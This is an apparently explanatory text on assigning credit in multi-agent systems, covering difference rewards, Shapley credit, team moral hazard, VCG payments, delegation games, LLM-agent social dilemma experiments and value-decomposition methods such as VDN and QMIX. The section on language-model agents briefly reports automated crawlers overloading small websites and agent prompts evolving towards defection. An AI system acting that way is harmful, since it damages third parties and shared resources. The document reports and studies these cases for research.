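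Another option is to average G itself over all the actions the member could have taken and subtract the result from G. If the upstream turbine is equally likely to run at full power or to steer, the average is 14.5, so the turbine receives −0.5 for full power and +0.5 for steering. Under mild assumptions, this version has the highest learnability of any difference reward. However, the average depends on the probability of each action, which changes as the member learns from the reward.

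The calculation also grows quickly with the number of steps. Tumer and colleagues note that an agent choosing among four moves at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. They averaged over only the latest move, treating all four directions as equally likely. This shortcut gave good results, but no better than removing the agent.

### Shapley credit

Difference rewards generally don't add up to G. When the upstream turbine steers, its difference reward is 8 and the downstream turbine's is 15 − 9 = 6. These total 14, although the farm produces 15. If lifting a table is worth 10 and takes two robots, each receives 10, so the total is 20. If two rovers take equally good photographs of the same rock, each receives 0, because the group would have had an equally good photograph without that rover's.

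During training this mismatch is harmless, since nobody has to pay the rewards out of a budget. It matters when someone has to divide a fixed sum of money or report how much each member contributed. *Shapley credit*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, always adds up to the total. It is a member's average contribution over all the orders in which the group could form. With v(S) for what a group S achieves without the other members, member *i*'s credit is

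φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that excludes member *i*, and |S| is the number of members in S. Shapley proved that only this rule divides the whole total, treats interchangeable members equally, gives nothing to a member that never adds anything, and allows the credits from separate tasks to be added.

Let v(S) be the most that a set S of the turbines can produce. The upstream turbine alone would run at full power and produce 10, the downstream turbine alone would produce 7, and the two together would produce 15.

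| Order | Upstream turbine adds | Downstream turbine adds |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream first | 10 | 5 |
| Downstream first | 8 | 7 |
| Average (Shapley credit) | 9 | 6 |

The credits are 9 and 6, which sum to 15. The downstream turbine adds only 5 when it joins second, because steering to accommodate it reduces the upstream turbine's output by 1 unit. The difference reward for the downstream turbine is 6, because the calculation removes that turbine but keeps the upstream one at its steering angle.

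Shapley credit works less well as a reward to learn from. There are at least two ways to turn it into a reward for the upstream turbine's action:

| Reward for the upstream turbine | Runs at full | Steers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward (default off) | 7 | 8 |
| Shapley credit, smaller groups at their best | 8.5 | 9 |
| Shapley credit, actions held fixed | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The second row uses the actual G for the whole group and the best possible result for every smaller group. Only the actual G depends on what the members did, and it has a weight of 1/n in each member's credit. The reward is factored, but it equals G/n plus a constant, so a member learns from it no faster than from G.

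In the third row, every turbine's action stays fixed in all the groups. Half of the upstream turbine's credit then comes from the case where it stands alone, and steering loses it 1 unit there. This cancels the 1 unit that steering gains for the whole farm, so the turbine has no incentive to steer. The difference reward is therefore usually better for a designer who wants members to learn quickly, and Shapley credit is better kept for sharing out results afterwards.

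### What each scheme costs to compute

A shared reward requires the designer to calculate G once per joint action. Difference rewards also require calculating G once more for each member, with that member left out.

| Scheme | Values of G for 10 members | Values of G for 30 members |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 | 1 |
| Difference reward | 11 | 31 |
| Shapley credit | 1,024 | about 1.07 billion |

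The designer can estimate Shapley credit from a random sample of the orders in which members join the group. For 30 members, 200 orders take about 6,000 evaluations, and halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. If the calculation lets each smaller group act at its best, the designer must also find the best joint action for every group in the sample.

Whether the evaluations can be made at all may matter more than how many are needed. A wind farm's meters record only what the turbines produced, so the designer needs a formula or a model to estimate what they would have produced with one turbine off. Yliniemi and colleagues say that a simple approximation that removes much of the noise often brings large gains over a shared reward. For turbines, the designer could include only the nearest neighbours downwind.

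### Early experiments: a crowded bar

Researchers tested difference rewards in simulations from the late 1990s on. Tumer co-wrote the papers on all the experiments described here, and the researchers had a formula for G in every case, so conditions favoured the theory.

Brian Arthur's 1994 bar problem concerns people who enjoy a bar only if it isn't too crowded. In Wolpert and colleagues' version, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights every week. A night with *x* visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors, and the collective reward G is the sum of these values over the seven nights. Having six visitors every night would take only 42 agents, a quarter of the total. Each agent keeps an estimate of its reward for each night, updates it after each visit, and chooses less randomly over time.

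The researchers compared three rewards. The following results come from one typical run, at week 2,000.

| Reward | Attendance | G for the week |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of the night's value | About the same every night | 3.25 |
| Shared reward | In between | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | Six agents on each of six nights, 132 on the other | 13.05 |

An equal share of a night's value is e^(−x/6), which is highest on the emptiest night. The agents therefore spread out until every night has about 24 visitors, which is far too many. These shares add up to G, so they meet the weaker condition that Wolpert and colleagues reject.

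With the difference reward, an agent that attends on a night with 23 others receives about −0.06, because its presence makes the night worse. On a night with 131 others, the night's value is already almost zero, so one more visitor does no harm. The best arrangement overcrowds one night to prevent overcrowding on the other six, and the agents found it without a central planner.

The shared reward also eventually led to the best result, as expected of a factored reward, but it took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. When only one night counted towards G, the shared reward took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. Wolpert and colleagues point out that the difference reward also requires less information, since an agent needs only the attendance on its own night, whereas the shared reward depends on all seven.

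### Internet routing

Wolpert, Tumer and Frank's *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic* applied the idea to two small simulated networks. Under the usual method, shortest-path routing, each router sends its traffic by the route with the least delay for that traffic, regardless of the congestion this causes for others. In the paper, G was the total delay, which the group had to minimise. Each member was a pair of a router and a final destination, and all members with the same destination received the same difference reward, which compared the total delay with and without their traffic. Packets carried a running total of this reward, and the destination sent the sum back to the routers.

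The researchers tested three controllers. Two had full data on recent traffic at every router, and the third learned from local observations. The table gives the average delays over 50 runs.

| Network and load | Shortest path, full knowledge | Difference reward, full knowledge | Difference reward, local learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, light | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| A, medium | 1.26 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
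| A, heavy | 2.17 | 1.93 | 2.06 |
| B, light | 2.13 | 1.92 | 2.05 |
| B, medium | 4.37 | 3.96 | 4.19 |
| B, heavy | 6.94 | 6.35 | 6.82 |

With full knowledge, the difference reward cut delays by 8.5% to 15%. The local learner cut them by about 2% to 6%, but it chose at random between its own preferred route and the route that the shortest-path method would pick with full knowledge, so the experiment doesn't show how well routers would do with local information alone.

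### Grid worlds and rovers

The bar agents made one choice a week. Tumer and Agogino tested longer sequences of actions on a grid with tokens, a simplified model of rovers collecting rock samples. G was the total value of the tokens the group collected in an episode. In one test, 40 agents moved for 20 steps on a 20-by-20 grid, and in another, 100 agents moved for 32 steps on a 32-by-32 grid. The most valuable tokens were in one corner.

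Agents that received the value of their own tokens did worse than agents that moved at random, because they all headed for the same corner. Agents with a shared reward did slightly better but learned slowly. Agents with difference rewards did very well. In the larger group, calculating those rewards by replacing an agent's action with an average one clearly worked better than calculating them by removing the agent.

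The researchers also increased the number of agents from 10 to 100, and enlarged the grid and extended the time limit to keep the task equally hard. Performance fell rapidly with the shared reward but changed little with difference rewards. Performance with the selfish reward improved when the area around the best tokens was also rich, because agents that crowded there still collected something useful. Whether selfish rewards cause problems therefore depends on how much the agents interfere with each other.

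Yliniemi and colleagues used freely moving rovers that had to observe points of interest. One valuable point lay on the right of the area and several less valuable ones on the left. The best plan was to send one rover right and spread the others out on the left. Each rover had a small neural network that used eight sensor readings to set how far the rover moved and turned.

The researchers mapped where each reward agreed with G. The selfish reward penalised rovers for crossing the empty region on the way to the valuable point, even though the team needed one to cross. A difference reward based on what each rover could sense nearby opened two corridors where a rover could cross without a penalty.

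That local version can assign credit wrongly when two rovers on opposite sides of a point don't detect each other, because each then takes full credit for observing it. Even so, the difference reward held up well when the researchers shortened the sensing range. Teams with a shared reward did worse as the range fell, but they recovered slightly at the shortest ranges. Yliniemi and colleagues think they recovered because rovers that can't detect one another behave more like selfish ones.

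### Ten thousand sensors

Difference rewards alone eventually fail as groups grow. In *Combining reward shaping and hierarchies for scaling to large multiagent systems* (2016), HolmesParker, Agogino and Tumer had up to 10,000 faulty sensors choose which of them should be on. Each sensor has a fixed error, and G depends on the average error of the active ones, which should be as close to zero as possible. Two inaccurate sensors can therefore do better together than one more accurate sensor. For example, errors of −0.19 and 0.21 average 0.01, which is closer to zero than a single sensor's error of −0.05. Adding a third sensor with an error of 0.54 raises the average to about 0.19.

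With up to 1,000 sensors, difference rewards outperformed the other methods by up to nearly three orders of magnitude. In larger groups, the version of the difference reward that removes the sensor got worse. A sensor that is off receives 0, whether or not being off was a good choice. If a sensor does harm when it first turns on, it learns to stay off and rarely turns on again, even after the other sensors have changed. The reward still ranks the sensor's actions correctly at every moment, but the sensor gets too little information to follow that ranking. In the group of 10,000, fewer than 10% of the sensors ended up on, while the theoretical optimum is about half.

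The version that subtracts an average over both actions also gives sensors feedback for being off, and it continued to work with 10,000 sensors. But it left nearly 80% of them on, so it didn't find the optimum either.

HolmesParker and colleagues then divided the 10,000 sensors into random teams of 25, 50, 100 or 200. The sensors first learned to minimise their own team's error. After 5,000 rounds their policies stayed fixed, and one controller per team learned whether to include that team in the overall reading. This cut the information each sensor had to process by about 99%. Combining teams with difference rewards worked orders of magnitude better than either method alone. With a shared reward, the same teams barely matched the single best sensor.

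The sensors' rewards in this arrangement are not factored with respect to G. Suppose two teams of equal size have average errors of 0.02 and −0.02, so the overall error is zero. If the first team improves its error to 0, the overall error becomes −0.01, which is worse. The large gain suggests that in a very big group it can be worth accepting some misalignment with G so that each member learns alongside fewer others.

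## Groups whose members keep interests of their own

Difference rewards and the other schemes for dividing G require the designer to choose the reward each member learns from. The designer cannot do this when the members serve different owners. G is still useful as a benchmark, because an analyst can work out the best value of G the members could reach together and compare it with the value they do reach.

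### The price of anarchy

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) describes two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beachfront road. If both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront road.

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does. It gets 3 points instead of 2 if the other car is also there, and 6 instead of 0 if it isn't. Both therefore take the motorway, for a total of 6, but the total would be 8 if one took the beachfront. The *price of anarchy* is the best total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, so here it is 8/6, or about 1.33. For the two turbines with rival owners, it is 15/14, or about 1.07.

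The ratio depends on where the scoring scale sets zero. Adding 10 points to every score lowers it to 28/26, or about 1.08, although the cars still lose 2 points. Sourbut and colleagues describe the price of anarchy as a difference in welfare, which avoids this problem. The ratio can also be high when nobody's interests conflict. In the earlier table of As and Bs, both members receive the same reward, but the equilibria are worth 10 and 6, so the price of anarchy is 1.67. A convention would fix that case without the change in incentives that the cars need.

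### Why sharing out the output fails

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström showed the limits of the obvious change, which is to give every member a share of the group's result.

Suppose four members each produce output equal to their effort *e*, at a private cost of e²/2. One more unit of effort adds 1 to output and *e* to cost, so the best effort is 1. The group then produces 4 at a cost of 2, which leaves a surplus of 2. If the members split the output equally, each keeps only a quarter of what its own extra effort produces, so it stops at an effort of 0.25 and the group's surplus falls to 0.875. This is *free-riding*, contributing little while sharing in the reward for others' work, and it gets worse as the group grows.

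| Members | Effort of each | Surplus | Best surplus | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 2 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 5 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.995 | 50 | 2% |

By Holmström's theorem, if members' pay depends only on total output and always adds up to it, no way of dividing the output makes the efforts that are best for the group an equilibrium. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) gives a proof that also covers pay rules with sudden jumps, such as bonuses and fines.

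Suppose all four members work at an effort of 1, and one cuts its effort to 0.9. It saves 0.095 in costs, and output falls from 4 to 3.9. Nobody can tell who did it, so a rule that deters all four members must cut everyone's pay by at least 0.095. Those cuts total at least 0.38, but the group has only 0.1 less to hand out.

One remedy is to observe more than the total. *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (Holmström, 2016) states the *informativeness principle*, which says that an additional signal is valuable if and only if it adds information about what the agent did. A log of each member's actions usually adds such information. A measurement of the wind can too, because it helps to separate poor work from bad luck.

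Another way is to pay the members less than the whole output. Following Border's method, each member could receive 0.9 if output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. A member then gains 0.4 after costs by working and nothing by slacking. The members receive 3.6 of the 4 units, and someone outside the group keeps the rest.

This remedy has weaknesses. All four members doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a member working alone would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn its 0.9. The outsider keeps 0.4 if the group reaches the target but 3.9 if the group just misses it, so it could afford to bribe one member to slack. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, adds that the remedy doesn't generally work when members dislike risk. For such members, a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member after a poor result, can reach the optimum in a wider range of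 cases than any other contract that pays out exactly what the group produces.

*A New Solution for the Moral Hazard Problem in Team Production* proposes a competition between teams, in which the team that contributes least pays the team that contributes most, in proportion to the difference. If two of the four-member teams compete and the payment is three times the difference in output, a member's extra unit of output adds 1 unit to its team's production and 3 to its team's net transfer. The member's quarter of those 4 units is 1, so its best effort is 1, whatever anybody else does. The payments cancel out between the teams. This doesn't contradict Holmström's theorem, because the scheme uses two outputs instead of one total. In the paper's experiment with a public goods game, contributions almost reached the optimum with suitable parameters. However, a small difference in output can lead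 to a large payment. In the example, a team that produces 3 units because of a broken machine, while its rival produces 4, has to pay over all 3.

Software differs from a team of employees because training rewards don't have to come out of a budget. A designer can credit the whole output of 4 to each of the four members. Each then compares the full value of its extra effort with the cost of that effort, and works at an effort of 1. *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973) makes a similar point about employees: if their pay is a "success indicator" and not money, it doesn't have to add up to a fixed fraction of the organisation's payoff. But crediting each member with the whole output works only for members that the designer trains. If the reward has to be money that different owners can spend, the theorem applies again.

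### Payments that restore the collective optimum

Owners may also hide what they know. Before becoming an economist, Holmström collected data for a model to help the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom divide investment among its factories. Factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. He grew concerned about gaming and recommended abandoning the project.

Groves studied the same problem in organisations like the one he modelled with Radner, where subunit managers report local conditions to a head who allocates resources. Managers whose pay depends on their own subunit's results may gain by sending false information.

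The solution is to pay each member the total value that the *other* members report for the chosen decision. The member's own result plus this payment equals G if the others report honestly. The head chooses the decision with the highest reported total, so a member that reports truthfully makes the head maximise what that member receives. The head can also subtract any amount that doesn't depend on the member's report, because this doesn't change which report is best for the member. Difference rewards similarly subtract from G a term that doesn't depend on the member's own action.

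The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule charges each member the best total the others could have had without it, minus the total they get with it. Suppose three robots value the next use of a lift at 9, 6 and 2 euros. The first robot gets the lift. The others get nothing but could have had 6 euros of value without it, so it pays 6 and gains 3. This gain equals its contribution to G, since the best total is 9 with it and 6 without it. Bidding more than 9 wouldn't change the price, and bidding less than 6 would lose it the lift. For a single item, the rule is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

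The payments rarely balance. Suppose a coordinator uses them to persuade the rival turbine owners to steer, measuring gains and losses against running at full power. The upstream owner receives the downstream owner's gain of 2 units, and the downstream owner pays for the upstream owner's loss of 1. Both end up 1 unit better off, at 11 and 5. But steering raises the farm's output by only 1 unit, so the coordinator has to supply the other unit. The owners could instead agree between themselves on a payment of 1.5, which would balance, but then each has a reason to lie in the negotiation. The upstream owner could claim that it loses 1.9 units by steering. In the lift auction the imbalance goes the other way, because the winner's 6 euros leave the group.

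Collusion can defeat the rule. Suppose shops 1 and 2 each prefer lift timetable X by 2 euros, while shop 3 prefers timetable Y by 10 euros. With honest reports, Y wins. If shops 1 and 2 both claim to prefer X by 20 euros, X wins. Neither of them pays, because the other's report alone would have been enough for X to win. The three shops together are 6 euros worse off than under Y.

The case for honest reporting also assumes that members know their own values and choose whatever benefits them most. Groves further assumes that one subunit's observations carry no information about another's, which would be false for two turbines in the same wind. Even members who report truthfully may not work carefully afterwards. Holmström, who once proposed bringing a market for funds inside Ahlstrom, now thinks that attempts to bring markets inside firms are generally misguided and that strong financial incentives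 within firms can be very harmful. He cites the bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

### Learned prices and auctions

A coordinator may not be able to ask members to report their values, for example because those values are too complicated to write down. *Coordination and Communication of Autonomous Subsystems in Cyber Physical Systems* (Li, 2020) has the coordinator learn them from behaviour. The coordinator sees what each subsystem does but not its utility function. It sets prices and infers from the responses how much each subsystem values a little more or less of each action. The subsystems first announce their actions, then carry them out once the announcements settle.

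For example, suppose a drone flies at speed 4 when the price is 2 per unit of speed, and at speed 3 when the price is 4. If its utility is quadratic, as in one of Li's versions, another unit of speed must be worth 10 minus twice the drone's current speed. The coordinator can then calculate that a price of 6 will slow the drone to speed 2.

Li assumes that each subsystem chooses its best action at the current price. A drone that anticipated the calculation could fly at speed 2 when the price is only 2, and so keep the price there. It would then pay 4 instead of 12 for the same speed. Li also considers only the reward of the next step and leaves long-term reward to later work.

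Chang and Kaushik (2020), in *Decentralized reinforcement learning*, use auctions to build a single decision-maker out of self-interested parts. Each possible action is an agent that bids for the right to act in the current situation. The winner pays the second-highest bid. It receives any reward from the environment, plus the discounted highest bid at the next step, as if it were selling the new situation to the next winner.

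Suppose a robot can either pick up a nearby parcel worth 7 or open a door with a parcel worth 10 behind it. Once the door is open, the "fetch" agent bids 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, opening the door is therefore worth 9 to the "open" agent, which outbids the agent that would pick up the nearby parcel. The robot takes the optimal action and opens the door, although no agent was trying to maximise the robot's total reward.

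Chang and Kaushik also give every agent a clone. Because the clone bids the same amount, the second-highest bid equals the highest. Before discounting, the winner therefore pays the amount credited to its predecessor. Without clones, the winner could pay less, and the designer would have to make up the difference.

The best policy is an equilibrium when the agents know what each situation is worth to them. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the paper behind Chang and Kaushik's article, drops this assumption and has the agents learn their valuations by trial and error. In one test, a simulated robot that had learned to reach a green goal had to reach a blue one instead. The society of agents adapted much more efficiently than two conventional learners, perhaps because each agent had to adjust only its own bids. Chang and Kaushik call the evidence suggestive. Only one agent acts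 at a time, and none has an outside owner, so the result is more relevant to assigning credit within a system than to reconciling rival companies.

### Members that act for someone else

A member that serves an owner may serve that owner badly. Sourbut and colleagues use the term *delegation games* for situations in which several people, or *principals*, each delegate to their own agent, and only the agents act. Control fails when an agent doesn't act on its principal's preferences, and cooperation fails when the agents don't work well together, even if each acts on its principal's preferences.

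In the example with two cars, the passengers' preferences differ from the cars' scores.

| Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' scores | Passengers' values | Passengers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| Motorway | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Beachfront | Motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 | 10 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 3 |

Both cars take the motorway, which gives the passengers half of the best total. Better cooperation alone might not help much, because the cars reach their own best total of 8 whichever car takes the beachfront, while the passengers get either 6 or 10. Better control alone isn't guaranteed to work either. If each car adopted its passenger's values, the outcomes worth 6 and 10 would both be equilibria, because neither passenger would gain if only one car changed its route.

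Sourbut and colleagues divide each kind of failure into a problem of preferences and a problem of ability, and measure both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Control | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How closely the agents' preferences match one another |
| Capabilities | How much an agent achieves of what it could, given what the others do | How far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best total |

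Any of the four measures can provably vary while the other three stay the same. Perfect control can still leave the principals with almost the worst possible result in the game's only equilibrium. Even perfect scores for alignment between agents and principals and for both kinds of capability don't guarantee the principals' best total, because the agents' utilities may be scaled differently from the principals'. If one car's scores were ten times as large as the other's, maximising their sum would favour that car's passenger.

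In small random games, the principals' welfare rose with each of the four measures when the others were set to 0.9. Alignment mattered more than capabilities, which Sourbut and colleagues attribute to coordination being easy in such small games. Alignment was also much easier to estimate from data. To estimate capabilities, they had to assume that an observer sees the agents acting both alone and together. An owner who has only seen an agent work in a group can't tell whether a poor result is the agent's fault.

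### Social dilemmas among language-model agents

In a *social dilemma*, each member does better by not cooperating, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which programs collecting training data for language models overloaded small code-hosting websites and took some of them down.

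Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini were tested in three games of 20 rounds. In each round, every player either cooperates or defects, knowing only how many players cooperated before.

- In the public goods game, a player keeps 1 unit or contributes it. The game doubles the contributions and divides them equally among all players.
- In the collective-risk game, every player receives 2 units if at least half of them contribute. A player that doesn't contribute keeps 1 extra unit.
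- In the common-pool game, players harvest a resource that regrows, and heavy harvesting can destroy it.

Willis and colleagues prompted each model for either a collective strategy, which puts the group's welfare first, or a selfish one. The model first described the strategy in words and then turned it into code. The researchers generated 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in all. Having the strategies as code let them simulate large groups without querying the models in every round.

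In groups that mixed selfish and collective strategies from a single model, welfare fell as the selfish share grew, but the pattern differed between models. In the public goods game, groups of Gemini strategies did well even when all were selfish, while welfare for the other two models collapsed once the collective share fell to about 40%. Gemini's good results did not carry over to the common-pool game, where groups of 64 collective Gemini strategies reached only half of the possible welfare.

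They then simulated 512 users who could copy one another. In each generation, the users' agents played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each user compared results with one other user and was more likely to adopt that user's model and attitude if the other user had earned more. The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total and 100% at the best.

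| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common pool | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help because some consist entirely of collective agents, which earn more than most other users and are therefore copied. If half of all users are collective, one in 16 groups of 4 is entirely collective, but practically no group of 64 is. In the public goods game, the payoffs also account for part of the difference. A contributor gets back half of its unit in a group of 4 but only 3% in a group of 64, so members of the larger group are more tempted not to contribute.

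The models were small and set to low reasoning effort, and the agents couldn't communicate or punish anyone. The results varied with how strongly users responded to differences in earnings, although larger groups remained riskier. The study is better evidence that copying successful users can ruin a shared resource than it is for any particular percentage.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) let five models choose every move in a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, there is a probability *p* that they lose everything they have left. The group does best by contributing nothing if *p* is below 0.5, and an average of 20 units each if *p* is above 0.5.

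Four of the five models contributed about 20 units each at every positive level of risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, although this helped nobody. Most of the models contributed less at zero risk when told that only their own final payoff mattered. They therefore cooperated mostly out of habit, whatever the stakes. This is a problem for influencing such agents with payments, because Groves's argument assumes that members choose whatever pays them most.

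Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection between the models, and their result at first appears to contradict that of Willis and colleagues. In a population of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. At p = 0.9, the selected groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share.

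Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that played together, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six members and enlarged the population they came from. Within one group, whoever contributes least always earns most. In a larger population, agents in failing groups also compete with agents in successful ones, so ruining one's own group becomes a disadvantage. A designer who can't change the agents' goals may still be able to choose how many of them share a resource and which agents' results their owners can compare.

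### Sharing part of the reward

A group can do well even if its members adopt only part of the collective reward. Suppose each member weights its own result by 1 and everyone else's by λ. A member with λ = 0 is selfish, and one with λ = 1 maximises the sum of all members' results. The value of λ at which cooperation becomes worthwhile for a member depends on the situation.

| Situation | Cooperation pays if λ is above |
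|---|---|
| A car leaves the crowded motorway | 0.33 |
| A player contributes to the public good, group of 4 | 0.33 |
| A player contributes to the public good, group of 64 | 0.49 |
| The upstream turbine steers | 0.50 |

For example, steering reduces the upstream turbine's output by 1 unit and increases the downstream one's by 2, so the upstream turbine gains from steering only if λ is more than 1/2. In these cases, raising λ changes nothing until it passes the threshold. Raising it further doesn't increase the total, and it makes the reward noisier to learn from.

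Smaller teams are another form of partial sharing. If Holmström's four members form two pairs, and each pair splits its own output, each member keeps half of what it adds. Each member's effort rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the total surplus rises from 0.875 to 1.5. This requires measuring each pair's output separately, and it works less well if the pairs interfere with each other, because neither pair has a reason to consider its effect on the other. Competition between groups can also keep agents cooperative. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment in which prompts for language-model agents evolved towards defection when selection acted on individuals, but stayed prosocial when it acted on groups.

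Rival owners can create a partial collective reward by exchanging shares. Suppose each turbine company gives the other 40% of its output. The upstream owner then receives 7.6 units if its turbine runs at full power and 7.8 if it steers, so it steers. It received 10 units before the exchange, so it will also want a fixed payment of at least 2.2. The downstream owner can pay up to 3.2 without losing by the deal, because its income rises from 4 units to 7.2. No outsider has to add money. But each company now keeps only 60% of the output its maintenance adds, so both have a reason to spend less on maintenance, just as Holmström's four members had a reason to work less.

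## Training members together so that they can act apart

A designer who owns every member doesn't have to give them incentives to cooperate, and can use all their data. The members can learn together in a simulator, where one program records every observation and action, and act separately afterwards. Researchers call this *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach for cooperative groups and a design principle that many algorithms follow.

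During training, the learning program may use the full state of the world, the joint action and every member's observations. Amato also includes anything else that a member will lack later, such as the other members' policies. After training, each member keeps only its own policy, which uses that member's observations and any messages the design allows. For example, a program that trains ten turbines in a simulated wind field can read the wind speed at every point of the farm, while each finished controller reads only the gauge on its own turbine.

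A single collective reward, G, suits this arrangement because it rates the joint action as a whole. One estimate of future G can therefore guide the training of all the members, and no member loses anything when the others learn from its data. If the members have different owners, those owners may still refuse to pool their data. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) notes that central training may be infeasible in fully distributed systems or where privacy is critical.

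### Between one controller and separate learners

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sets CTDE beside two alternatives.

| Approach | Learning uses | Each action depends on |
|---|---|---|
| One central controller | Everyone's observations | Everyone's observations |
| CTDE | Everyone's observations | The member's own observations |
| Independent learners | The member's own observations | The member's own observations |

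A central controller has to choose among joint actions whose number grows exponentially with the number of members, and it can also learn to leave some members idle. In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) found that in simple two-player maze tasks, one player did the work and the other became "lazy". They compare this to training two footballers using their team's goals as the reward. The team does worse when the weaker shooter practises shooting, so that player learns not to shoot.

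Independent learners treat one another as part of the environment, which keeps changing because they are all learning. Suppose one of the two table-lifting robots lifts while its partner tries a random action. The table stays on the floor, and the first robot can't tell whether lifting is a bad idea or its partner was only experimenting. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018) point out in *QMIX* that independent learners are not guaranteed to converge, however long they explore, although they often do surprisingly well in practice.

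### Splitting the value of a joint action

Many CTDE methods extend Q-learning. An *action value*, Q, estimates the total discounted reward that will follow an action if the agent acts well from then on. After each action, the agent moves its estimate towards a target. The target is the reward it received plus γ times the highest Q available in the new situation. With a reward of 2, γ = 0.9 and a highest next value of 10, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11. The agent picks the action with the highest Q.

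For a group, Q depends on the joint action and on every member's history. A large group has too many joint actions to list, and no member knows the histories of the others. Sunehag and colleagues' method, the value decomposition network (VDN), therefore approximates the group's value by a sum:

Q_total = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

Here hᵢ is member *i*'s own history and aᵢ its own action. Training repeats four steps:

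1. Each member's network reads hᵢ and produces one number for each action open to that member.
2. The program adds up the numbers for the actions that the members actually took.
3. It compares this sum with the target, which it calculates from the collective reward.
4. It adjusts all the networks to bring the sum closer to the target.

Suppose two members' numbers are 3 and 4 and the target is 9. The sum is 2 too low, so training raises both numbers. Neither member receives a reward of its own. Their numbers only have to add up to a good estimate for the group, and neither member's numbers have to predict any particular reward.

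A sum is highest when each of its terms is highest, so each member can look up its own best action and ignore the rest. Ten turbines with five possible angles compare 50 numbers in total, instead of nearly ten million. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, call the general condition *individual-global-max*: the members' separate best choices together form the best joint choice. In symbols,

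argmax Q_total(a₁, …, aₙ) = (argmax Q₁(a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(aₙ))

where argmax means the action, or joint action, with the highest value.

Addition is not the only way to meet this condition. QMIX, the method of Rashid and colleagues, combines the members' numbers with a *mixing network*, which must satisfy

∂Q_total / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every member *i*

In QMIX, raising one member's value never lowers the total, so the group still gets the highest total when each member chooses the action with its highest Qᵢ. QMIX ensures this by keeping the mixing network's weights non-negative. Separate networks take the full state as input and set those weights, so the state can influence the mixture in any way. For instance, one turbine's value could count heavily in a northerly wind and hardly at all in a westerly one. The members don't need the mixing network after training.

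Rashid and colleagues show the difference in a two-step game. Member 1 first chooses between two situations. In the safe one, every joint action earns 7. The table gives the rewards in the other situation and the values each method learned while the members acted at random.

| Members' actions | Reward | VDN's estimate | QMIX's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A and B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
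| B and A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B and B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

If the joint value is a sum of the members' separate values, a member's switch from A to B has to add the same amount whatever its partner does. In the game, the switch adds 1 if the partner chooses A and 7 if the partner chooses B. The additive estimates with the smallest squared error are −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5, close to what VDN learned. VDN would have picked the right joint action in this situation, but it expected only about 6.5 from it, so it chose the safe 7 instead, while QMIX earned 8.

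### When separate best choices go wrong

Both methods fail on another table, from Son and colleagues. The numbers are again the collective reward.

| | Member 2: A | Member 2: B | Member 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Member 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Member 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Member 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

After 20,000 steps of random actions, VDN and QMIX had both settled on a combination of B and C, which earns 0 when the members could have earned 8.

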